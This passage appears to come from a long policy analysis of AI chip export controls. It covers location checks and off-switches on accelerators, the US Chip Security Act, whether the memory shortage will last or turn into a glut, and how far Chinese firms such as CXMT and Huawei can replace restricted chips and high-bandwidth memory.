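Based on earlier Epoch AI data, Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones irrelevant to leading AI development. At a nine-month doubling time, the formula gives 92 to 97 per cent coverage by the end of that period, so the two approaches agree fairly well. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer started work.

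After 18 months, the old chips might provide only a quarter of the world's capacity, but they could still do as much work as before. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, those chips could by then also train models that would originally have needed about 15 times as much computation (6^1.5). High coverage therefore helps to control the most advanced models more than it helps to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach.

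Software avoids much of this problem because owners can install it on chips they already have. A location check that worked on the H100 could cover a large part of the installed base within months if owners had to run it. But the most secure mechanisms require new chips.

### Costs in a tight market

The extra chip area is probably the smallest drawback. If off-switches made each processor 0.5 per cent larger, wafers that would have produced a million processors would produce about 5,000 fewer. The number of finished accelerators might not fall at all if memory and packaging still limit production, as they did in 2025.

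A sealed enclosure with its own processor would cost more because it needs extra parts, assembly and testing, and must not interfere with cooling or repairs. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne think data-centre owners might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to meet a regulation and 20 per cent with high-level political support. For a $1 billion data centre, those increases would be $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million. If false alarms caused the enclosure to disable one chip in a thousand each year, the owner of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would lose another $3 million a year. A guarantee processor could also slow communication between chips, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much.

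The largest cost is likely to come from delaying new chips. Nvidia's data-centre business brings in about $36 billion a month, so the company has a strong reason not to risk delaying a new product for a security feature that few customers want. Each month of delay would cost Nvidia much less than $36 billion if customers bought the previous generation instead, but it would still slow the growth of computing power in a market that is already short of it. Adding the feature to a generation still in the early stages of design would avoid most of the delay, but the mechanism would take longer to arrive.

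The shortage makes it harder for customers to refuse chips with location checks, because they have few other suppliers. Once supply recovers, some foreign customers might prefer Chinese accelerators without American location checks. Governments could therefore impose the checks more easily during the shortage, although that is also when manufacturers are most reluctant to disrupt production.

Ansari sees a similar time limit, because governments can require these mechanisms only while a few cooperative companies make the advanced chips. Developing the strongest mechanisms could take about as long as that lasts.

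### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are close to requiring a modest version of these ideas. Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, with Democrat Bill Foster among the original co-sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

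The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The definition, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security. The department could choose location checks like those described above. But the act might add nothing new to the chips themselves, because the department could instead choose periodic inspections of data centres or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), accept statements from companies.

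The bill would require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there were signs of tampering. It would not require a chip to slow down or stop if it was in the wrong place.

Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, objects that inspections need to be random or at short notice, because owners who expect a visit can move incriminating equipment. The committee also extended the deadlines. The original bill gave the department 180 days to require basic mechanisms. The committee's version allows a year, plus up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, if the department decides to do so at all. The stronger mechanisms might therefore not be compulsory until late 2030.

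The act covers chips that leave the United States, so chips in American data centres would not need a mechanism. That is reasonable for tracking legal exports, but a smuggler could buy an untracked chip in the United States and ship it abroad.

Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed to join the annual defence bill, gave his approval on 3 December, according to Faisal. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that House Republicans released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote that week. The measure is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

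### Objections from chipmakers and foreign governments

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

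Foster supports the bill, so the recollection alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's decision less than three weeks later to require location software from some customers is much stronger. The claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to maintain when Nvidia makes it a condition for cloud providers. The association's objection is still fair for the more advanced mechanisms, which no one has tested at scale.

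Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, raised a separate objection to off-switches in a company blog post in August 2025. He argued that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The risk is real, since a thief who stole the signing keys for a licensing system could authorise smuggled chips, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable legitimate ones. Petrie proposes splitting control of the keys among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips and keeping backups in several countries. These steps would reduce the risk but not remove it. The objection is much weaker against location checks, which cannot turn chips off.

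For foreign governments, the main issue is sovereignty. A country whose hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on American chips would be reluctant to let the American government disable them. Ansari considers this the biggest obstacle to remote shutdown, ahead of any technical problem, and reports that some countries already suspect that compute governance is "AI protectionism". China has objected even to tracking, a milder control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

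Petrie and colleagues propose making the flexHEG design open source, so that any country could check it for hidden functions, and letting a group of governments control the rules. The system that destroys a chip after tampering would have no remote trigger. This would do more than a licence issued in Washington to address the fear of secret American control. But governments would still have to agree on who belongs to the group and what happens when members disagree, and nobody has worked this out in detail.

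Supporters of the Chip Security Act offer importing countries a more immediate benefit. According to the Act's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. A country such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might accept location checks in exchange for more chips, especially during a shortage. But the passage does not oblige the United States to send them, and American export policy has changed often enough to make buyers cautious.

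## Will the shortage last or turn into a glut?

Several arguments about controls depend on how long chips stay scarce. During a shortage, a chipmaker loses few sales to an export ban, and its customers have few alternatives to a chip with location checks. A glut would change both. Memory will very probably stay scarce through 2027, because buyers have already reserved much of that year's output and the new factories will only be starting up. The evidence for a shortage lasting until 2030 is much weaker.

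### What the memory makers expect

With each announcement, Micron has extended its forecast of how long the shortage will last. In December 2025 it expected supply to stay well short of demand "through and beyond 2026" (MarketBeat, 2025). By the following summer, its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, was telling investors that the shortage would outlast 2027, according to a transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call* (2026). On a 30 September call, Mehrotra said that supply would be much tighter in Micron's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and that the company could not see when supply would catch up with demand, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the call.

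Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix has the longest forecast, warning that the shortage could continue through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

All three companies profit when customers expect scarcity, because worried customers sign contracts earlier and accept higher prices. Micron's gross margin reached 87 per cent in its latest quarter, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). On the day SK Hynix listed on Nasdaq, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, forecast a shortage until 2030 (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026).

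Team Group, a Taiwanese firm further down the supply chain that buys memory chips and sells finished modules, also expects the shortage to worsen until the end of 2027. Its chief executive said in November that the company could not get enough chips despite having supply contracts and had to pay extra on the spot market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis*. Team Group gains from rising prices on any stock it holds, so it is not neutral either. IDC, a market research firm that doesn't sell memory, expects some relief in the second half of 2028.

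### When new factories will help

Micron said in September 2025 that its first new Idaho factory would produce wafers in the second half of 2027, and three months later it moved the date up to mid-2027. As of early 2026, SK Hynix planned to open the first clean room at its Yongin site in February 2027. Samsung has said its fifth plant at Pyeongtaek will start operating in 2028.

If memory plants take one to two years after opening to reach full output, as TSMC's do, the Idaho factory will reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2029. That fits IDC's forecast that the shortage will ease in late 2028. Phone and PC makers may have to wait longer, because IDC expects AI and server customers to get the new output first (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

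Micron is now spending far more on expansion. It plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half. In December 2025 it had planned about $20 billion for all of 2026. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, which can't produce anything until Micron installs equipment in them.

SK Hynix has been more cautious. It is investing at least 40 trillion won this year, less than half of the 83.3 trillion won operating profit it made in the third quarter alone. It plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from gains on its stake in another memory maker, Kioxia. It seems to be trying to avoid overbuilding. Besides money, other factors limit how quickly new capacity arrives. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies blame increasingly complex manufacturing, and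 Fortune (2026) cites a lack of workers and the years it takes to build clean rooms.

### What long-term agreements guarantee

Micron's "take-or-pay" agreements require customers to pay for a minimum amount of memory even if they no longer want it. In the summer of 2026, the agreements guaranteed Micron at least $100 billion in revenue, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers backed them with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are promises by a bank to pay. By the end of September, the guaranteed revenue had grown to about $150 billion and the deposits and other backing to $32 billion, with some agreements lasting until 2031.

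Micron's sales are now $54.2 billion a quarter, so the $150 billion equals just over eight months of sales at the current rate, spread over as much as five years. The deposits and other backing cover about a fifth of it. If a customer refused to pay its share of the rest, Micron would have to renegotiate or sue.

The agreements are more informative about 2027. Customers have committed to more than 75 per cent of Micron's output for that year, and SK Hynix has already sold over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements already tie up about half of all DRAM and NAND capacity.

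A take-or-pay contract protects the seller's income, but it does not keep memory scarce. A cloud company that ended up with more memory than it needed would still have to pay for the chips, and could resell them. Spot prices might then fall sharply while contract prices held up, and small buyers would pay less than the cloud companies instead of more. The contracts also encourage expansion, which would add to any later glut. Micron's chief financial officer said they gave the company enough certainty about demand to start building new factories.

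### Why memory booms usually end in a glut

Memory makers tend to order new factories when prices are high. The factories open years later, often at about the same time, and by then demand may have weakened. Factories cost so much to build that their owners usually keep them running as long as each chip sells for more than it costs to make.

TrendForce's contract prices for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip show how far prices can fall:

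- **2018–2019:** from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.81 in December 2019, a fall of 66 per cent.
- **2021–2023:** from $4.10 in September 2021 to $1.30 in September 2023, a fall of 68 per cent.

The same kind of chip cost $27.50 in October 2026. If the price fell by two-thirds, to about $9, it would still be higher than at the 2018 peak. A normal memory bust could therefore make investors' forecasts badly wrong and still leave PC makers paying more than in any earlier boom.

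The industry has also consolidated since its worst busts. Qimonda of Germany filed for insolvency in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, which left three large manufacturers that can more easily hold back production. All three did so in 2022 and 2023, but prices still fell by two-thirds. CXMT's expansion makes this strategy less effective.

Double ordering can hide the point at which a shortage becomes a glut. Suppose a company needs 100 units of memory but expects suppliers to deliver only half of what it orders, so it orders 200. If other customers do the same, suppliers receive orders for twice the real demand and may build factories to meet it. Once deliveries improve, customers cancel the extra orders. Take-or-pay contracts make canceling more expensive, but they cover only part of the market.

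Some data-centre companies are buying chips before they have the electricity to run them, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). These purchases bring forward demand from later years. If power connections stay slow, the companies will eventually have enough chips in storage to order fewer.

### What could reduce demand?

A cut in AI spending is the most serious threat to memory prices. Demand for memory responds little to price, which made memory so expensive and would also make its price fall quickly. Suppose data centres buy 60 of every 100 units of memory, the middle of CSIS's range, and then reduce their purchases by a fifth. That would leave 52 units for other buyers instead of 40. The price would fall by 58 per cent if those buyers' elasticity of demand were 0.3 (1 − 1.3^(−1 ÷ 0.3)), and by 23 per cent if it were 1.

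*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that fears of oversupply had stalled a rally in memory shares. By late October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak, even though the company had just reported record profits. Ganglani attributes the fall to delays in building data centres and doubts about whether AI investments will pay off. The Bank of Korea estimated that a cut in spending by large American technology companies could reduce South Korea's exports by up to $100 billion compared with earlier forecasts, about a tenth of what the country is on course to export this year.

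Weak sales of phones and PCs matter less. IDC expects about 314 million fewer phones to ship in 2027 than in 2025, and its figures imply about 69 million fewer PCs. At 4 gigabytes a phone and 16 a PC, these devices would have used about 2.4 exabytes of DRAM, or 6 per cent of the 40 exabytes that the *Commercial Times* gave as global capacity for 2026. That is only about half the growth in output that Pant's forecast implied for this year, so servers could easily absorb the unused memory.

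Software that saves memory is harder to judge. TurboQuant, a method Google researchers published in 2025, compresses the KV cache, the model's record of the conversation so far. It stores each number in about 3.5 bits instead of the usual 16, with no loss of quality in the researchers' tests. In the earlier example of a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card, the cache would shrink from 6.6 gibibytes to about 1.4. Total memory use would fall by only 23 per cent, from 22.2 gibibytes to 17.0, because the method does not compress the model's weights.

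TurboQuant saves more memory as conversations get longer, so it would help most with AI agents, which often work through very long tasks. But a cloud company could use the spare memory to serve more customers or run longer tasks instead of buying less memory. As long as customers want more computing power than the company can supply, TurboQuant is more likely to increase AI use than to reduce memory orders.

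### How well have the forecasts done?

IDC's smartphone forecasts are a useful test because the firm has published them regularly throughout the shortage. In 2025, IDC cut its forecast for 2026 from a rise of 1.2 per cent to a fall of 0.9 per cent (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025). In 2026 it cut the forecast three more times, to falls of 13 per cent (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026), 13.9 per cent (IDC, 2026) and 16.7 per cent (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). TechSpot and Gangwar report the newest figures.

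| Date of forecast | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 | Expected relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | −0.9% | – | – |
| 26 February 2026 | −12.9% | +2% | Memory prices stabilise by mid-2027 |
| 26 May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | Supply returns to normal in 2028 |
| 26 August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% | Prices rise until at least 2028 |
| Early December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | Some relief in the second half of 2028 |

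The August figure for 2027 is calculated from the size of the later revision. IDC changed its forecast for 2026 from a fall of 0.9 per cent to a fall of 16.7 per cent in less than nine months, but has since reversed part of that change.

IDC's downside case for 2026 was a fall in global PC shipments of up to 5 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*. IDC acknowledged in *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) that by February the outlook was worse than its most pessimistic scenario.

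The improvement since August is smaller than it looks. IDC raised its forecast for 2026 by about 35 million phones but cut 2027 by 72 million. Part of this is probably shipments moving from 2027 to 2026. IDC reported in October that some companies had raised their production plans despite poor sales because they expected parts to be harder to get in 2027.

Between February and December, IDC pushed back its expected date for relief by at least a year. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated a shortage might still be underestimating it. But all these revisions come from a single upswing, so they don't show whether IDC would foresee a downturn. An error of 12 percentage points within three months is also large enough that a glut in 2028 remains possible.

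### Two kinds of glut

The effect of a glut on controls would depend on its cause. If new factories catch up while AI companies keep spending, memory will become cheaper but accelerators will stay in demand. If AI companies cut their spending, accelerators will become plentiful too.

Cheaper memory alone would do little to weaken chip controls. HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, so halving its price would cut that cost by about a third. Nvidia could keep the saving as profit as long as it had more orders than it could fill. More HBM would let Nvidia make more accelerators if TSMC could supply the packaging and processors. Home users would gain from cheaper graphics cards, but *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC's analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if the AI boom slows.

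A slump in AI spending would put used accelerators on the market. It would also slow the spread of any mechanism built into new chips.

### Why data-centre parts do not fit home PCs

A home user could not move the HBM from an old accelerator into a PC. The manufacturer bonds the stacks beside the processor inside a sealed package, and each HBM3 stack has a data connection 1,024 bits wide, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. In practice, HBM is useful only while someone runs the accelerator it belongs to.

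Ordinary server memory is closer to what a PC needs, but most of it still does not fit. DDR5 server modules use a different supply voltage and have their notch in a different place. Their chips are often similar to those in PC modules, so a workshop could remove them and build PC modules. Memory makers can help consumers more easily by switching new production from server modules to PC modules.

Complete accelerators are also hard to use at home. Most H100s are modules that have no video output and plug into a special server board. An Nvidia server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, about seven times what a standard American household outlet can supply continuously. Nvidia's newer rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs roughly 120 kilowatts and liquid cooling. Hobbyists do run older Nvidia V100 modules at home with adapter boards, so some accelerators will eventually reach home users,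 mostly once they are outdated.

### How long accelerators last

Accelerators can outlast the company that bought them. In 2025, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet depreciated their servers over an estimated life of roughly five to six years, but chips may run for longer or become uneconomic sooner.

Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how often chips fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta blamed about 220 interruptions on faulty GPUs or their memory. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of chips would fail each year and 62 per cent would still work after five years. Restarting or repairing a machine fixes some faults, so the true survival rate is probably higher.

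Many owners will replace working chips even if the boom continues, because newer accelerators do more calculations per unit of electricity. A data centre with a fixed power supply can increase its output by replacing old accelerators with new ones. The used accelerators will come onto the market, though buyers will pay more for them than they would in a slump.

### Who could use second-hand accelerators?

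An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a buyer would need about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to reach the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule. The servers would draw just under a megawatt before cooling.

Many organisations could supply that much power, including universities, small cloud companies, factories and former cryptocurrency mines. At full speed, a cluster of this size would take 154 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Electricity for the servers over that time would cost about $360,000 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A real run would take two or three times as long and cost proportionally more, but the electricity bill would still be small compared with the cost of new chips. The buyer would also need fast networking and engineers to keep the cluster running.

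Other cloud companies would probably buy most of the surplus chips, since they already have suitable buildings. The risk for export controls is that more parties would be selling chips. American rules still apply to re-exported used chips, but officials would have to watch dealers, bankrupt cloud companies, and lenders that had accepted chips as collateral, as well as Nvidia and its main customers.

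A slump could also make smuggling more profitable. In the earlier example, an accelerator cost $30,000 elsewhere and $45,000 in China, and the smuggler's expected profit was $4,000. Suppose a glut cuts the prices to $15,000 elsewhere and $35,000 in China. With the same costs and risks, the expected profit rises to $9,000. If both prices fell by the same amount, the profit would not change, so the effect would depend largely on whether export controls kept chips scarce in China.

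### Would governments still restrict sales?

Export bans would cost chipmakers more during a glut. In the earlier example, a company could make 100 chips and had 130 orders, including 10 from China, so it still sold everything after a ban. If total orders fell to 80, with 10 still from China, the same ban would cut its sales by an eighth. The company would have a much stronger reason to lobby against the ban, and could point to idle factories and lost jobs.

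In a glut, some restrictions would also loosen without any lobbying. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales requires exporters to certify that American customers will not face delays. That is easy when chips are plentiful, though the limit of 50 per cent of American volume would still apply. Lawmakers who expect a glut therefore have a reason to prefer a ban like the AI Overwatch Act's, which would apply regardless of supply.

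If AI demand slumps, South Korea might become less willing to go along with American limits on HBM. Its exports have surged because of AI, and in a slump Samsung and SK Hynix would need new customers while China still wanted the memory. This is an inference from their incentives, since neither company has had much unsold HBM during the boom.

A glut could weaken support for controls on accelerators but strengthen support for restrictions on Chinese memory. Apple would have less need for ordinary memory chips from CXMT, and Micron, with new American factories to fill, would push harder to keep Chinese competitors out.

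### Early signs of a turn

Spot prices usually react before contract prices, because spot buyers can stop buying at any time. In 2018, spot prices fell below contract prices before contract prices began to drop. Team Group's chief executive said in November 2026 that spot prices were still 30 to 50 per cent above contract prices.

Inventories are another early sign. IDC warned that the phone makers now raising production could end up with too much stock if demand stays weak. They could then order less for a few months, but that would matter less than cloud companies delaying deliveries or asking to renegotiate take-or-pay contracts.

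Memory makers' spending is more informative about supply than their share prices. When Micron shifts its spending from buildings to equipment, extra output should be much closer. Share prices have already fallen, but they are noisy. SK Hynix's rose by 10.9 per cent in one day after its October results.

The rental and resale prices of accelerators are the most useful figures for chip controls. If memory became cheaper while those prices held steady, the likely cause would be new memory factories. If memory prices fell along with rental and resale prices, AI companies would probably be cutting back, and officials would need to start watching the second-hand market.

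## Can Chinese factories replace restricted chips and memory?

Controls on chips will matter less if China learns to make its own, even if chips stay scarce. Chinese factories already make ordinary memory in large volumes, but they have only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They also make AI processors, but those Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

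### Ordinary memory

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, took 9 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). That was up from 5 per cent a year earlier but down from 10 per cent in the second quarter. Counterpoint thinks the share could fall further as Korean companies sell more of the newest HBM.

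CXMT's revenue for the quarter was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times the figure a year earlier. Its gross margin was 89.5 per cent, slightly higher than Micron's. It expected a net profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) for the first nine months of the year (Li, 2026, *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*). It lost 5.3 billion yuan in the same months of 2025.

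Most of this money comes from the shortage. If CXMT's prices rose about 4.2-fold over the year, in line with the earlier estimate for the whole market, the same chips would have brought in 28 billion yuan at the old prices. Production costs were about 12 billion yuan, so gross profit would have been 16 billion instead of 106 billion. On this estimate, higher prices account for 85 per cent of the gross profit. The true share may be higher, because the contract price of DDR5 rose about 5.5-fold.

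곽 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입*, reports that CXMT also raised up to 66.6 billion yuan (about $10 billion) when it listed its shares in July. Nine months of profit brought in about twice as much. Together, they total roughly $30 billion, more than the $25 billion that Micron plans to invest in the first half of its 2027 financial year. Money no longer limits CXMT's growth, though the company will not spend all of this on factories. Its chairman has proposed using 1 to 2 billion yuan to buy back shares.

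CXMT's output has grown much less than its revenue. Dividing the sevenfold rise in revenue by the two price estimates suggests that it shipped 30 to 70 per cent more memory than a year earlier. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors in November that its three fabs were running closer to capacity and getting more working chips from each wafer, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Zhang, 2026).

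CXMT sells DDR5 and LPDDR5X, the current standards for PCs and phones, so its chips can replace foreign ones in most everyday products if it can make enough of them. At the market's average price of $1.90 per gigabit, its third-quarter revenue would correspond to sales of about 1.2 billion gigabytes. At 8 gigabytes each, the phones that Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo shipped that quarter would use half of that, leaving the other half for Chinese companies' PCs, servers and other products.

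Foreign buyers may therefore have to wait. CXMT was already running at full capacity in August. In a note reported by Zafar, analysts at Korea Investment & Securities said Chinese producers had moved capacity from phone memory to server memory to meet domestic needs, which left Chinese phone makers short of memory. The analysts thought Beijing could stop CXMT from selling abroad even if Washington allowed it. CXMT has since signed long-term agreements with several major customers, which will leave less memory for new ones.

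YMTC, the NAND maker, has probably had a similar windfall, since NAND prices rose about 4.4-fold in the year to the third quarter. Han says that YMTC, like CXMT, is trying to win North American cloud companies as customers.

Chinese companies can buy ordinary memory from Samsung or Micron, and American controls were never meant to stop them. CXMT's success in ordinary memory is therefore weak evidence that the controls are failing. CXMT is now using its profits from that business to try to make HBM, which matters more.

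### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT has started making HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E chips met specifications in late October, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) attributes these yields to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. That is consistent with a Korean newspaper's report in June that CXMT had caught up with its Korean rivals on HBM3.

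CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production within two months. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, among the recipients and reports that limited production had begun by 7 December. Nobody appears to have published how many stacks CXMT is making.

Low yields make HBM very expensive in ordinary memory that CXMT could have made instead. If the usual three-to-one ratio in wafer capacity reflects SK Hynix's yield of 70 per cent, then:

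- at a yield of 30 per cent, the ratio is 3 × 70 ÷ 30 = 7
- at a yield of 20 per cent, the ratio is 3 × 70 ÷ 20 = 10.5.

Ordinary DRAM sells for about $15 a gigabyte. To earn as much from a wafer of HBM as from a wafer of ordinary DRAM, CXMT would have to charge roughly $106 to $160 a gigabyte, or $10,000 to $15,000 for the 96 gigabytes in one version of Huawei's newest AI processor. Epoch AI assumes the whole processor sells for about $20,000. The calculation ignores the extra cost of stacking and any state support, but it shows that the shortage's high prices, which pay for CXMT's research, also increase the revenue it gives up on every wafer it uses for HBM.

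Popa's sources said that HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. Chinese chip designers may pay that much because they have few alternatives. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent in September.

Chinese processors have so far relied heavily on foreign memory. Epoch AI notes that a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of it came from stockpiles that predate the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's remaining Samsung stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025, could supply about 430,000 more 910Cs, and assumes in its model that Huawei uses all of this memory in 2026.

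Chinese-made HBM is far from replacing that supply. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and another Chinese company, XMC, will together make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 processors with 96 gigabytes each. That total, about 23 million gigabytes, would equip only 80,000 of Nvidia's B300s. It is equal to about 2 per cent of the ordinary memory that CXMT probably makes in one quarter.

### How Huawei works around the HBM shortage

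Huawei has designed its processors around the memory it can get. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million in 2026, as follows:

| Processor | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Low-power DRAM or something similar, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

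Half of the processors therefore need no HBM. With 128 gigabytes of memory each, the 750,000 chips would use about 96 million gigabytes, or around 8 per cent of CXMT's estimated output for one quarter.

The disadvantage is that the 950PR's memory is slower, delivering 1.6 terabytes a second compared with 4 for the 950DT and 8 for the B300. A processor has to read a language model's weights from memory to generate each piece of an answer. With 100 gigabytes of weights, the 950PR could read them all at most 16 times a second, the 950DT 40 times and the B300 80 times. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed, and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

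This workaround makes the HBM controls less effective at limiting China's ability to run models than you would expect from Huawei's HBM supply alone. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the 950DT matches the B300 in memory speed per dollar. A Chinese cloud company could serve customers with such chips if it could get enough of them and the electricity to run them.

### Does China have enough processor capacity?

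SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes many of Huawei's processors and could probably make far more of them than Huawei has memory for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

A rough calculation shows how little of this Huawei needs. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer holds roughly 143 of them. If defects are scattered evenly, the share of dies without one is:

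yield = e^(−area × defect density)

At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is e^(−4 × 0.2), or 45 per cent. Each wafer then gives about 64 good dies, enough for 32 processors. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 2,800 wafers a month, less than 5 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026. Even if the yield were a quarter of 45 per cent, they would take less than a fifth of that capacity.

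The same formula helps explain why Huawei made its dies smaller. At the same defect density, the 910C's two dies, which each measured about 665 square millimetres, would have a yield of only 26 per cent. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because it now depends more on SMIC, whereas many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

Huawei may soon have its own factories. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Huawei was building three fabs, which together would have more capacity than SMIC then had on comparable lines. The extra logic capacity will not help Huawei much until it has enough memory to match.

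Manufacturing is also slow. According to a JP Morgan estimate in The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*, an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make from a blank wafer, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. The longer production time delays increases in production but does not reduce monthly output once the line is full.

### Total computing power compared with Nvidia's

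Huawei is close to Nvidia in the number of AI chips shipped in China, but that number doesn't account for how powerful each chip is. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators there and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to IDC figures that Zhang cites. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent in a year.

To compare total computing power, analysts convert each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes one method, which divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Epoch AI uses total processing performance, the measure in American export rules. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 each. Nvidia's 5.9 million will equal 23 million H100s, or 3.9 each. Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is then:

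(1.5 ÷ 5.9) × (0.59 ÷ 3.9) = 0.038, or 3.8 per cent

The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6 per cent. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Nvidia's more mature software uses more of its chips' capacity.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached similar results from different assumptions. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and more than double its output in 2026. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei did make 800,000 in 2025, so forecasters had underestimated Huawei, but this mattered little to the comparison with Nvidia because Nvidia was growing so quickly.

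| Estimate | Huawei's chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power | Main limit on Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2025 | 800,000 | 5% | SMIC's 7-nanometre process |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2026 | 2 million | 4% | SMIC's 7-nanometre process |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% | HBM |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2027 | 4 million | 2% | SMIC's 7-nanometre process |
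| Epoch AI, 2028, with only Chinese HBM | – | about 1% | HBM and, increasingly, chip performance |

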